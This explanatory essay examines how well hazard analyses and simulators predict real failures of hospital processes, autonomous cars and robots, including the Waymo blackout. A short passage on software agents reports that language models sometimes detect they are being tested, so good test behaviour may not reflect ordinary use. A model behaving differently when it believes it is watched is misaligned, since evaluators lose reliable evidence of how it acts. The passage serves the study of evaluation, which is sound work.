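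Advocates promised only that experts would foresee most of the failures that matter, and some evidence supports this. Yang's team found that the near misses it had overlooked were significantly less severe than the failures it had listed. Most of the failures the British centre overlooked were delays, and none of its 38 incidents harmed anyone. The German list covered all but one of the adverse events.

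The evidence for this is weak, though. According to an earlier conference version of Yang's study, *Validating FMEA Against Incident Learning Data* (2014), the reporting system had rated 3 of the 13 overlooked events severe or critical. At the German hospital, the 16 added failures had similar risk scores to the original 23, perhaps because the researchers had excluded reports with negligible effects. Six adverse events are too few to show that a team will foresee the worst ones.

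### Two groups in one clinic

If good teams foresee most of what matters, two good teams should produce similar lists. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) tested this in a London service where pharmacists monitor patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two groups, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, analysed the service on the same day. They had the same experienced leaders and the same diagram of the clinic's tasks. One group used the structured what-if technique (SWIFT) for two hours and listed 61 risks. The other used a version of FMEA for six hours, including lunch, and listed 72.

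Of the 61 risks on the SWIFT list, 17 were also on the FMEA list, 11 partly matched an entry there, and 33 had no match. Of the 72 risks on the FMEA list, 16 had a full match on the SWIFT list, 14 had a partial match, and 42 had none. (The match counts differ because one entry sometimes corresponded to two on the other list.) The lists also differed on serious risks. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 risks that it thought needed further work, and none of them had a full match on the SWIFT list. Seven had no match, including writing down the wrong dose and failing to make sure that the patient understands the new dose.

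The experiment does not show whether the methods or the people caused the difference, because each method had only one group. Earlier evidence suggests that people matter a lot. The two antibiotic teams used the same method on the same process but, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, did not reach similar conclusions about the possible failures or their severity. The antibiotic study's count of 13 foreseen incidents therefore draws on two rather different lists. Either team alone would have foreseen at most 13, and possibly fewer.

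Potts and colleagues also compared both lists with what the clinic already knew from investigations of past incidents, staff interviews and meetings of its governance board. They gave no count, but the lists matched this evidence even less well than they matched each other. Both lists largely omitted communication with family doctors and other services, which the investigations had identified as a key problem. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle safety, although the clinic takes blood samples. The FMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it did not fit the procedure and never added it to the final list.

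Much of this is due to the diagram, which showed only tasks that the clinic controlled, so neither group had a box for what happens between the clinic and the family doctor. Similarly, a diagram of the cart's functions would show the cart calling the lift, but probably not the lift company changing the lift's software.

Nine of the ten participants said their session had identified the most serious hazards, and nine said there should have been more time.

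### Why omissions go unseen

Psychology experiments from 1978 help explain this confidence (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, *Fault Trees*, reprinted as a book chapter in 2012). The experiments used a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. It had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

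Some people saw the whole diagram, and others saw one from which the researchers had removed three of the six main branches. The instructions told everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover all possibilities. If people had noticed what was missing, they would have moved the share of the removed branches into "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average share that each group put there:

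| Participants and branches removed | Share with the full diagram | Share with branches removed | Share if nothing had been overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students; battery, fuel, other engine problems | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics; starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students whose diagram left out the battery, fuel and engine branches put 23 of every 100 failures under "other", when they should have put about 61 there. They gave most of the rest to the branches they could see. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also judged a car less likely to fail to start. So an incomplete list can hide particular dangers and make the whole machine seem safer.

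The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. They did a little better than that description suggests. With the same three branches missing, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", while the students moved only 16%. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still did not fully allow for what was missing. Expertise seems to help, though there were only 29 mechanics. A group that overlooks more than half of a gap this large can't be relied on to judge whether a list is complete.

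Three explanations are plausible. People may judge by what comes to mind, which leaves out causes that nobody has mentioned. They may think of a flat battery but count it under the starting system, because the categories are vague. Or they may reasonably assume that whoever drew the diagram included the important causes.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They changed the cover story to make the diagram more or less credible, asked people to think of causes of a fault, and separately observed how people sorted causes into categories. Failure to think of causes was consistently a problem. Vague categories made it worse when the diagram's designers could not remove the vagueness. Trust in the diagram explained none of the effect.

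Trust in the team was not why reviewers overlooked omissions, so a warning from the hospital to be suspicious will probably do little. Having reviewers write down ways the cart could fail before they see the designers' list should help more, because they would think of failures without being influenced by it. None of these studies tested that remedy on a real safety review.

The missing branches in the experiments were large and familiar, such as the car's battery, which made them easier to notice than the gaps in a safety review. But participants only had to estimate percentages, and nobody asked them to look for gaps, so a reviewer whose job is to find missing hazards may do better.

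The experiments do not fully explain the omitted doses, because the antibiotic teams started from a blank sheet. For the radiotherapy centre, Gilmore and Rowbottom give a simpler reason, which is that the discussion concentrated on people doing the wrong thing and hardly touched on people acting late or not at all. They suspect that the scoring contributed, because a team that must rate the severity of every failure tends to think of measurable physical harm, which delays often don't cause. They suggest that a team ask, at each step of the process, what makes sure that the step happens at all. For the cart, this would lead the team to ask who would notice if it never set out with the evening medicines.

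### Replies from the defenders

Defenders of structured analysis can reasonably object to these measurements because staff report only a small part of what goes wrong. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* cites a comparison in which a hospital's reporting system caught about 6% of the adverse events that reviewers found in patients' records, and another study in which voluntary reports covered 1% of prescribing errors. The antibiotic teams expected most of the failures they listed to happen at least once a month, while people who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The teams may have overestimated how often these failures happen, or they may have known about many incidents that nobody reported.

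Staff probably didn't report listed and unlisted failures at the same rate, so missing reports could distort the comparison. At the British centre, physicists and radiographers filed all 38 reports, so doctors' mistakes may be under-represented. At the German hospital, each listed failure had its own button, which could have made listed failures easier to report. It is hard to say whether better reporting would raise or lower the three-fifths figure.

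A second reply is that incident reports understate how many failures designers foresaw, because designers prevent some of the failures they list. Suppose the cart would have had 30 different failures in its first three years, and the designers listed 24 of them, a recall of 80%. If they prevent 15 of the 24, the incident reports will show 9 listed failures and 6 unlisted ones. Comparing the list with the reports will then give a recall of only 60%.

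This argument is plausible for the German study, in which staff never reported 12 of the 23 listed failures. Kornek and colleagues think most of the 12 were too rare to turn up in 15 months. For the rest, they cannot tell whether the failures were prevented or went unreported. But the argument does not apply to the antibiotic teams, because their incidents happened before they wrote their lists, so the lists could not have prevented them.

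There is also little evidence that the lists prevent incidents. In *Implementation of an FMEA-guided quality-improvement workflow is associated with improved setup accuracy*, 7 of 63 lung radiotherapy patients had an adverse event linked to the workflow when staff worked as usual, compared with 2 of 65 when an FMEA guided the work. That is encouraging, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.093). In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues (2026) note that FMEA studies usually recommend repairs but seldom report whether failures became rarer. In their own study, teams in a Finnish children's department analysed eight processes and listed 59 failure modes. The researchers judged the method suitable without checking the list against later incidents.

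The third reply is that different lists are a reason to use several teams. Potts and colleagues recommend combining several methods and sources of evidence, and the two clinic lists support this. If each partial match counts as half a match, the lists together contained about 110 different risks, and each group missed at least a third of them.

But a second team helps only if it notices something the first team missed. Both antibiotic teams overlooked omitted doses, and both clinic groups overlooked needles and the family doctors. Ten more groups given the same diagram might well have missed them too. A hospital that uses two teams for the cart should give them different starting points, such as a diagram of the cart's functions for one and a recording of a night on the ward for the other. It should also show both teams the incident reports from any similar machine, because hospital staff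 had already reported the failures that the antibiotic teams missed.

### A test for autonomous systems

Much of this argument could be settled for autonomous systems by comparing dated hazard lists with later recalls and incidents. The procedure would be simple:

1. Before release, the maker gives a dated copy of its list to somebody outside the company.
2. For a fixed period, the maker and the regulator collect every incident and recall, and every occasion on which a person had to step in.
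3. Two outsiders independently decide whether each event falls under an entry on the list.
4. For each listed failure that happened anyway, they record whether the maker had tried to prevent it.

The second step would avoid many of the problems that defenders raise about hospital data. A self-driving car records what it does, so the count need not depend on people filling in forms. If the records also include interventions, they will show some of the failures that people prevented. It would also help to keep records from early trials, because later records will not include failures that the designers removed before release.

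The third step is harder than it sounds. When two of the researchers in the London study first matched the clinic lists, their agreement was only moderate (0.48, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and they had to add a category for partial matches. Everyone would need to agree beforehand on how specific an entry has to be. The entry "The car responds wrongly to a closed lane" would match all of Waymo's freeway incursions in 2026. A more specific entry, such as "The car gives too much priority to other hazards in a construction zone", would match fewer, but an engineer would have known from it what to repair.

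The fourth step matters because foresight may not be the main problem, as Waymo's trouble with roadworks suggests. If most serious incidents turn out to have been foreseen but not properly fixed, makers should spend less on extending their lists of possible failures and more on checking that their repairs work.

American recall reports are public, and they describe each failure and give dates. Makers seldom publish their hazard lists, but outsiders could start with Czarnecki's catalogue of road hazards instead. They could save a copy now and compare it with the next three years of recalls that involve something a car met on the road.

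## Do failures found in simulation happen in the real world?

A simulator can produce thousands of failures at almost no cost. Waymo had already reported more than 15 billion miles of simulated driving, according to *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021). Sceptics reply that some simulated failures could never happen in the real world, and that simulators cannot reproduce every real failure.

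A simulation can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a simulated failure that the real machine would not have, such as a cart that skids on a ramp only because a programmer set the friction too low. False alarms lower the relevance of a search for failures. A miss is a real failure that the simulation did not produce, and it lowers the search's recall.

For anyone who has to approve a machine for use, missed failures are clearly worse than false alarms. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that false alarms may be tolerable but missed hazards are catastrophic. For a team that runs simulated tests before every software update, false alarms can do more damage, because engineers soon start to ignore the tests. A false alarm can also lead to a harmful fix. If the designers weaken the cart's brakes to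 prevent a skid that happens only in simulation, the real cart will take longer to stop.

### From the simulator to the track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, took simulated failures to a test track to find out whether they would happen there. They worked as follows:

1. They scanned and photographed streets at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California, and built a copy of them in a simulator.
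2. They described one scenario in Scenic, a programming language for such scenes. A car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates in the road and then walks on. The pedestrian could set off after 7 to 15 seconds, walk 4 to 7 metres before hesitating, and hesitate for 1 to 3 seconds.
3. They set a safety rule that the centre of the car must always stay more than 2.5 metres from the centre of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre.
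4. A program drew values from these ranges and ran 1,294 simulated tests, of which 2% broke the rule.
5. They chose seven tests to repeat on the track. Two had failed in simulation, three had passed but had settings close to those of failing tests, and two had passed with only passing tests around them.

The car was a 2018 Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving software. A motor pulled a dummy across the road, and someone started the motor by hand when a countdown ended. Eight people needed half a day to set up and another half day for about 25 runs.

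| Result in simulation | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distance in each track run |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 2.23 m | 2.06 m, 2.24 m, 4.02 m, 6.19 m |
| Failed | 1.91 m | 1.58 m, 2.24 m, 2.44 m, 3.24 m |
| Passed, close to failing tests | 4.05 m | 7.20 m, 7.89 m |
| Passed, close to failing tests | 4.78 m | 3.40 m, 8.01 m, 8.05 m, 8.48 m, 14.38 m |
| Passed, close to failing tests | 5.85 m | 1.94 m, 5.73 m, 6.36 m |
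| Passed, among passing tests | 5.45 m | 2.79 m, 7.85 m, 8.50 m |
| Passed, among passing tests | 5.95 m | 6.36 m, 9.00 m |

The two tests that had failed in simulation broke the rule in 5 of their 8 track runs. In the run with a closest distance of 2.06 metres, the car braked, crept forward while the dummy paused, and hit it. A pedestrian beside the car can be closer than that to its centre without touching it. The tests that had passed in simulation followed the rule in 14 of 15 track runs. In the other run, the closest distance was 1.94 metres, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

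These few runs suggest that the simulator's results help predict results on the track. If the two were unrelated and the runs were independent, a split at least this lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time. But the runs are too few to show how often simulated failures are real. With 5 out of 8, the true share could be from about 25% to about 90%, and the uncertainty is even greater because the eight runs come from only two tests. The five clean runs in the bottom two rows are even weaker evidence. If 45% of such runs broke the rule, five in a row would still be clean about 5% of the time.

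The test that produced the near miss at 1.94 metres had a larger margin in simulation (5.85 metres) than one of the two tests that the researchers considered robustly safe (5.45 metres). The warning sign was that tests with similar settings had failed. One case proves little, but it suggests that the designers of the hospital cart should distrust a simulated success if a small change in someone's timing would turn it into a collision, even if the cart had plenty of room.

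The track runs provide even less evidence about failures the simulator missed, because a small error rate among passing tests can hide a large share of the real failures. About 26 of the 1,294 simulated tests failed. If five-eighths of those would also fail on the track, that makes 16 real failures. If 1% of the 1,268 passing tests would fail there too, that adds another 13, and the simulator would have missed 13 of 29 real failures, or 45%.

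A test that fails both in simulation and on the track may also fail for different reasons in each. The researchers replayed the six unsafe track runs to find out what went wrong. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian dummy for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the dummy would walk around the car. In the other four, it kept switching between giving way and going first. Two runs of the same test failed for different reasons. The paper does not diagnose the simulated runs, so an engineer who fixed the fault seen in simulation might have left the one that caused the collision.

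### Real bugs taken back to the simulator

Researchers can also start with known failures and check whether a simulator could reproduce them. Timperley, Afzal and colleagues (2018), in *Crashing simulated planes is cheap*, collected 228 bugs that developers had fixed in ArduPilot, open-source software that steers drones, model planes and small ground vehicles. They concluded that only 10 of the bugs needed physical hardware and only 22 depended on surroundings such as wind, hills or a person throwing the plane to launch it, although they had expected most to be hard to reproduce in simulation.

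One bug stopped a drone from being armed again if a user had armed its motors twice in a row and then disarmed it. Another made the drone spin a motor when a user asked for the parachute. Both need only a command that nobody had tried, not realistic weather or scenery. But 81 of the bugs appeared only under particular settings, so a simulator that always runs the standard configuration would miss them.

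218 out of 228 is probably too favourable to simulation. Timperley and colleagues judged most of the bugs by reading the fix, and ran the faulty software for only some of them. For many bugs, they could not tell whether the bug was found in the field or in simulation, and ArduPilot's developers already tested every change in a simulator. Bugs that are hard to reproduce are also hard to fix, so they may be missing from a collection of fixed bugs.

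Simulation can help prevent a failure only if someone runs the right simulation in time. The European ExoMars lander crashed in October 2016, at a cost of about $350 million. When investigators later recreated the conditions in simulation, the simulated lander crashed too.

*The virtual lands of Oz* (Robert, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2020) avoided some of these problems by comparing simulated and field tests of the same machine, a small robot called Oz that weeds between rows of vegetables. Its French maker, Naïo Technologies, thought its simulator was too unrealistic for serious testing and usually ran only one simulated mission before testing in the field. The researchers instead generated many different virtual fields and compared the problems they found with notes from five field sessions.

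| Problem | Found in the field | Found in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable U-turns at the end of a row | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong direction after losing sight of the row | Yes | Yes |
| Poor alignment at the start of a row | Yes | Yes, after a change to the checks |
| Double vision of a single marker stake | Yes | No |
| Position errors after skidding | Yes | No |
| U-turns that take up more space than allowed | No | Yes |
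| Late stop after an error | No | Yes, but a false alarm |
| Excessive speed downhill | No | Yes, but a false alarm |

Four of the six problems found in simulation were real, and the simulation reproduced three of the five found in the field. (The table omits a ninth problem, which nobody could diagnose.) U-turns accounted for 15 of the 23 failures in the field notes, and Naïo eventually rewrote the U-turn software from scratch. A few dozen simulated missions would have exposed the U-turn problem before field testing.

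Simulation missed, or nearly missed, these problems for different reasons, and a better simulator would have helped only with the first, double vision. The simulated camera images were too crisp to produce it, a simplification that a designer might notice by checking what the simulator leaves out. The poor alignment did occur in simulation, but the researchers had switched off the check that might have caught it. They wrote a better check only after reading about the problem in the field notes, so without the field tests the simulation would have found two of the five problems. The robot also lost its way in real fields where many consecutive plants had failed to grow. The virtual rows never had more than three plants missing together, although the simulator could easily have left out more.

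Crude physics in the simulator caused the false alarm about downhill speeding, and a mistake in the simulation's scripts caused the one about the late stop. An automated search such as adaptive stress testing may make false alarms more common, because exploiting a mistake in the simulator can be the quickest way to produce a failure.

### The same test somewhere else

Two simulators that copy the world accurately should give the same result for the same test. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) checked this in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, using two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, and a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. They removed buildings and shadows, which left little more than a straight road and one person crossing it. In each simulator, a search program produced 400 tests that ended in a collision or a near miss.

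The warning system failed to detect the pedestrian in 229 of the PreScan tests. When the researchers repeated those tests in Pro-SiVIC, only 78 (34%) still failed. In contrast, 212 of the 236 failures found in Pro-SiVIC (90%) also occurred in PreScan. Of the 151 PreScan failures that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, 106 disappeared because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close. The simulators therefore differed mostly in how they moved the car and the pedestrian, and less in whether the system detected the pedestrian.

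Nobody repeated the tests on a road, so the experiment can't show which simulator was right. It suggests, though, that a general pattern transfers better than the result of a single test. In both simulators, the warning system failed every test in which the car drove at 72 kilometres per hour or faster. An engineer could reasonably act on that pattern without trusting any single simulated collision.

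*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) tested three neural networks that each steered a real car, one-sixteenth of full size, around a track, and also steered a simulated copy of it. In both settings, the researchers corrupted the camera images with noise, blur, artificial weather effects and similar changes, and scored how badly the car drove.

The scores matched in 165 of 285 comparisons (58%), including those in which both cars got round without trouble. The real car did worse in 76 comparisons (27%), and the simulated car in 44 (15%). With images designed to mislead the networks, the simulated car did worse in 16 of 36 comparisons, and the real car never did. So this simulator understated the danger from ordinary bad images and overstated the danger from deliberate attacks. The networks' steering commands hardly differed between the two settings, so a developer who had compared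 only those would have thought the simulator accurate. But the cars followed different paths, perhaps because of tyre friction, battery voltage and delays in the motors.

The real car failed 25 of the 86 tests that the simulated car had passed. Stocco and colleagues used the simulated images to predict which tests would fail. They ran the network several times on each image, with random parts of it switched off each time, and measured how much its outputs varied. Repeating on the real car only the half of the tests with the most variation would have caught 21 of the 25 failures and saved about 13 hours. The paper reports the four missed failures as 5% of all 86 tests, but their share of the real failures, 16%, is more relevant to safety.

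### The same test twice

A test may produce different results when it is repeated, even in the same simulator. Programmers call such a test flaky. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), 1% to 5% of simulated driving tests were flaky, depending on the definition of a failure. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites an experiment with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, in which a third of the scenarios were potentially flaky because of unintended randomness in the simulator.

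The machine's own software can also make results vary between runs. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists neural networks whose running time varies slightly, and delays in the messages between programs. Fremont and colleagues ran identical simulations five times each, and the car's path varied. Their simulator was deterministic, so the variation must have come from Apollo or from the link between Apollo and the simulator.

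Researchers often discard flaky tests, as the 2022 experiment did. That makes sense if the simulator is at fault, but it throws away real failures if the machine is. On the track, the same test produced a collision in one run and a distance of more than 6 metres in another. A cart that hits a walking frame once in five identical encounters has a serious fault, and a single simulated run would miss it 80% of the time. With ten runs, the chance of seeing it at least once is

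1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

It is therefore better to run each test several times and report how often it fails. Wide variation between runs is also worth reporting, since it may mean that the machine's behaviour depends on split-second timing.

### Combining simulators

Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2021, and the simulators and driving software have changed since. Newer work tries to use the disagreements between simulators. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) ran the same tests in two general-purpose simulators and prioritized failures that occurred in both. Together, the two simulators predicted failures in a digital twin (a virtual copy of one particular car) better than either one alone.

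In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025), the same driving software was tested on a 70-metre road with three bends, and it stayed in its lane in one simulator but left it in two others. The paper's program, MultiSim, runs each candidate test in two simulators and directs its search towards tests that fail in both. On average, 70% of the failures it found were valid, compared with 47% for a search in one simulator.

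"Valid" here means that the software failed in all three simulators in the experiment. Requiring agreement is a sensible way to filter out failures caused by the quirks of one simulator, but it can't filter out those caused by a mistake that all three share. It can also discard the most valuable findings. If only one simulator reproduces glare from a wet road, a failure caused by glare will occur only in that simulator and be rejected.

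The most detailed simulators are also slow, so *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) uses one for only some of its tests. The researchers first run a sample of tests in both a simple simulator and a detailed one, and train a program to predict from a test's settings whether the two will agree. During the search, a test goes to the simple simulator if the program is confident they will agree, and to the detailed one otherwise. The researchers lean towards the detailed simulator because they consider a missed failure worse than a spurious one. In the same time, SimFusion found on average 2.1 times as many failures confirmed in the detailed simulator as a search that used only that simulator, with 31% fewer detailed runs.

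SimFusion treats the detailed simulator as the truth, so its gains are in speed. The idea would be more useful to the hospital if a real corridor replaced the detailed simulator. The engineers could run a few hundred short trials in both the remaining simulator and the corridor, train a program to predict where the results differ, and use their time on the ward to test those cases.

### Software agents and their simulated users

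Developers of software agents also rely on simulation, but the hardest part to copy is usually a person. The simulated customers in *Vending-Bench* are silent, so they could never have revealed that an agent would give away its stock to anyone who argued well. Many developers now use a second language model as the customer, which can argue but may state requests more clearly than most people do, or show impatience less often. To find out, a developer could give real and simulated customers the same goals and the same agent, then compare which failures each group causes. Comparing only success rates could miss a difference, because the agent might fail with confused customers in one group and stubborn customers in the other.

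A capable model may also detect that it is in a test, and models sometimes write that they think they are being tested. Such a remark makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use, although it does not show that the model behaved differently as a result.

### Matched tests

Zhao and colleagues propose checking a simulator against the real world by comparing failure rates. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated scenarios (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points. At first, confidence is only 83%, so the engineers improve the simulator. A new set of 2,000 runs has 58 near misses (2.9%), which meets the requirement.

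This is a useful minimum, but Zhao and colleagues point out that two settings can have similar failure rates and very different failures. By this measure, a simulated cart that hits trolleys on 3% of its trips would match a real one that hits patients on 3%. The method also works poorly for rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 trips, there is a 95% chance that 500 real trips will include none.

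To settle the dispute for a particular machine and simulator, engineers would have to match individual failures in both directions:

share of simulated failures reproduced = simulated failures that also happen in reality ÷ simulated failures tried in reality

share of field failures reproducible = field failures that also happen in simulation ÷ field failures tried in simulation

Testers should choose which simulated failures to reproduce at random, since hand-picked ones may be unusually easy to reproduce. They should run each test several times in simulation and on the track, and compare why the system failed as well as whether it did. They should also repeat on the track a sample of the tests that the system passed in simulation, because repeating only the failed tests would not show which failures the simulator misses.

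About 100 simulated failures are enough to estimate the first share to within ten percentage points either way. Running each of them four times on a track, at the pace of the team in Concord, would take eight people only 16 days. The hospital could do it more cheaply, in an empty corridor with a dummy and a few trolleys.

Measuring the second share requires a log of real failures, which any company with machines in service already has. Waymo, for example, could test whether its simulator reproduces each case in 2026 when one of its cars entered a closed freeway lane. But a high share would show only that the simulator can produce such failures, as the ExoMars lander's simulator could. To learn how many real failures its simulations would have found in time, the company has to date and save its simulated failures before each release, as it must with its hazard list.

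## How many failures are left, and should designers prepare for surprise instead?

A company can compare the hazard list it saved before release with every later failure and still not know what will go wrong next. Some engineers conclude that companies should spend less on searching for hazards and more on building machines that detect unusual situations and respond safely.

There is a good case for preparing for surprise. A search for failures ends when the time or money runs out, and nobody can tell whether the list is complete. The world keeps changing after the machine goes into service, and ordinary events can combine in more ways than anyone could list. Designers don't need a complete list for a general response to work. A cart that stops whenever its scanner readings make no sense will stop for another robot's laser, for ointment smeared on the lens, and for causes that nobody has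 thought of.

The chemical industry has run systematic hazard studies since the 1960s, so it is a fair test of whether the search for hazards ever ends. In *Unknown Risk*, Lindhout (2019) describes a significant gap between the accidents that companies' safety systems foresee and the major accidents that happen. He says such accidents have posed a nearly constant threat in the Netherlands and Belgium for 35 years. He concludes that hazard identification can never be finished, but he wants safety engineers to keep looking. He also points out that experts sometimes recognise a danger and accept it to save money. A machine that copes well with surprise would not correct that decision.

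### Rules for events that nobody listed

Marron and colleagues propose giving machines rules that use abstract terms, such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". Designers define separately which sensor readings count as not understanding, and what slowing down means for each machine. A car on a highway would reduce its speed, while a robot on a factory floor would stop at once. Several of their other principles would suit the hospital cart:

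- The machine should monitor itself and notice when an action has not worked. A cart that has called the same lift six times should try something else.
- It should investigate. A gentle push can show whether the thing in its path is an empty cardboard box.
- It should watch what others do. In Japan in 2011, some drivers probably escaped the tsunami because they saw the cars ahead turn round.
- It should have another way to finish the job, or hand it over. A taxi that cannot complete a trip should find its passenger another ride.
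- It should ask for help. The designers have to settle in advance whom it contacts, whether that helper is nearby or remote, what skills the helper needs and what information the machine sends.

Marron and colleagues did not test these principles. The rule about slowing down also depends on a prediction, because somebody has to decide beforehand which readings count as signs of confusion. Uber's software, for instance, kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg, but nobody had programmed it to treat those changes as a sign of confusion.

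### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had prepared for dark lights. Its cars treat them as four-way stops and sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day.

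In a timeline for California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that some signals were out by noon but that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above the usual level, the remote workers fell behind, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its rides at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that Waymo logged as needing outside help, though some of these had other causes, such as congestion. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself.

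The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably counted each stop as a separate car. It also says that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. One ambulance was delayed 40 minutes, and Waymo cars obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation.

Outside experts first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. Waymo blames the backlog of confirmation requests. It had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. So Waymo had foreseen dark traffic signals, but had not prepared for so many requests at once.

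In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith recalls that he and a colleague had already called for emergency plans that allow for overwhelmed remote assistants. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at the federal road-safety agency, told Axios that the blackout was "not an edge case" because California loses power all the time. A team with a guideword table could have found the problem by applying "more" to "ask for confirmation", though this is easier to see in hindsight.

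Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. Operational and software failures are hard to separate here, because the cars' software controlled how often they sent requests.

### How a queue fails

Asking for help is a remedy for surprise, and on December 20 it became the bottleneck. Simple arithmetic explains how this can happen within an hour:

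backlog = (requests per minute − answers per minute) × minutes

Suppose the remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute. If 18 arrive each minute, most cars wait only briefly. If 25 arrive, an increase of less than 40%, the backlog grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait seven and a half minutes, which is too long for the service to be of any use.

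The figures above are invented because the real ones are secret. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance workers are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Waymo and six other companies refused to say how often their cars ask for help. Without that number, nobody outside the companies can work out how large an emergency their staff could handle.

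Smith suspects that a poorly managed queue can cause worse delays than a staff shortage alone. Photographs from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. A worker who answers requests in the order they arrive may clear a car to move while the car blocking it is still waiting for an answer.

Remote workers can also give cars wrong information. All seven companies told the senator's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

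After the blackout, Waymo added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic signals and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. Both measures are sensible, but neither covers emergencies in which the signals still work. Around the Fourth of July, 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, 2026). The mayor then asked for statewide standards for autonomous vehicles during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

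On November 18, a storm flooded several streets and Waymo cars got stuck again (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). This time the company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*. Five days later, it stopped all service in the city before the next storms arrived (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Stopping early is probably the right response to a storm, but it depends on a forecast, so it won't work for an earthquake, whose timing nobody can predict.

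### Estimating how many failures are left

How much a company should spend on coping with surprise depends partly on how many failures its search has missed. Two calculations give a rough estimate of the number left, and two others estimate how likely someone is to encounter one. The number and the likelihood can differ greatly. As Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) point out in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, ten defects behind an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen.

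One way to estimate the number is to compare two lists. Suppose one team lists 30 ways the cart could fail, another lists 25, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found 10 of the first team's 30, or a third. If it found a third of all the failures that exist, its 25 must be a third of 75:

total ≈ first list × second list ÷ overlap = 30 × 25 ÷ 10 = 75

The teams have found 30 + 25 − 10 = 45 different failures between them, so about 30 are left.

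Ecologists developed this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. *Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* sets out four assumptions. For hazard lists, they mean that:

- the set of possible failures does not change between the two lists
- whoever compares the lists matches the entries correctly
- the teams work independently
- every failure is equally easy to find

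Even if all four hold, the estimate is rough. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses an adjusted formula that adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. For the cart, this formula gives about 72, with a 95% range from roughly 47 to 98.

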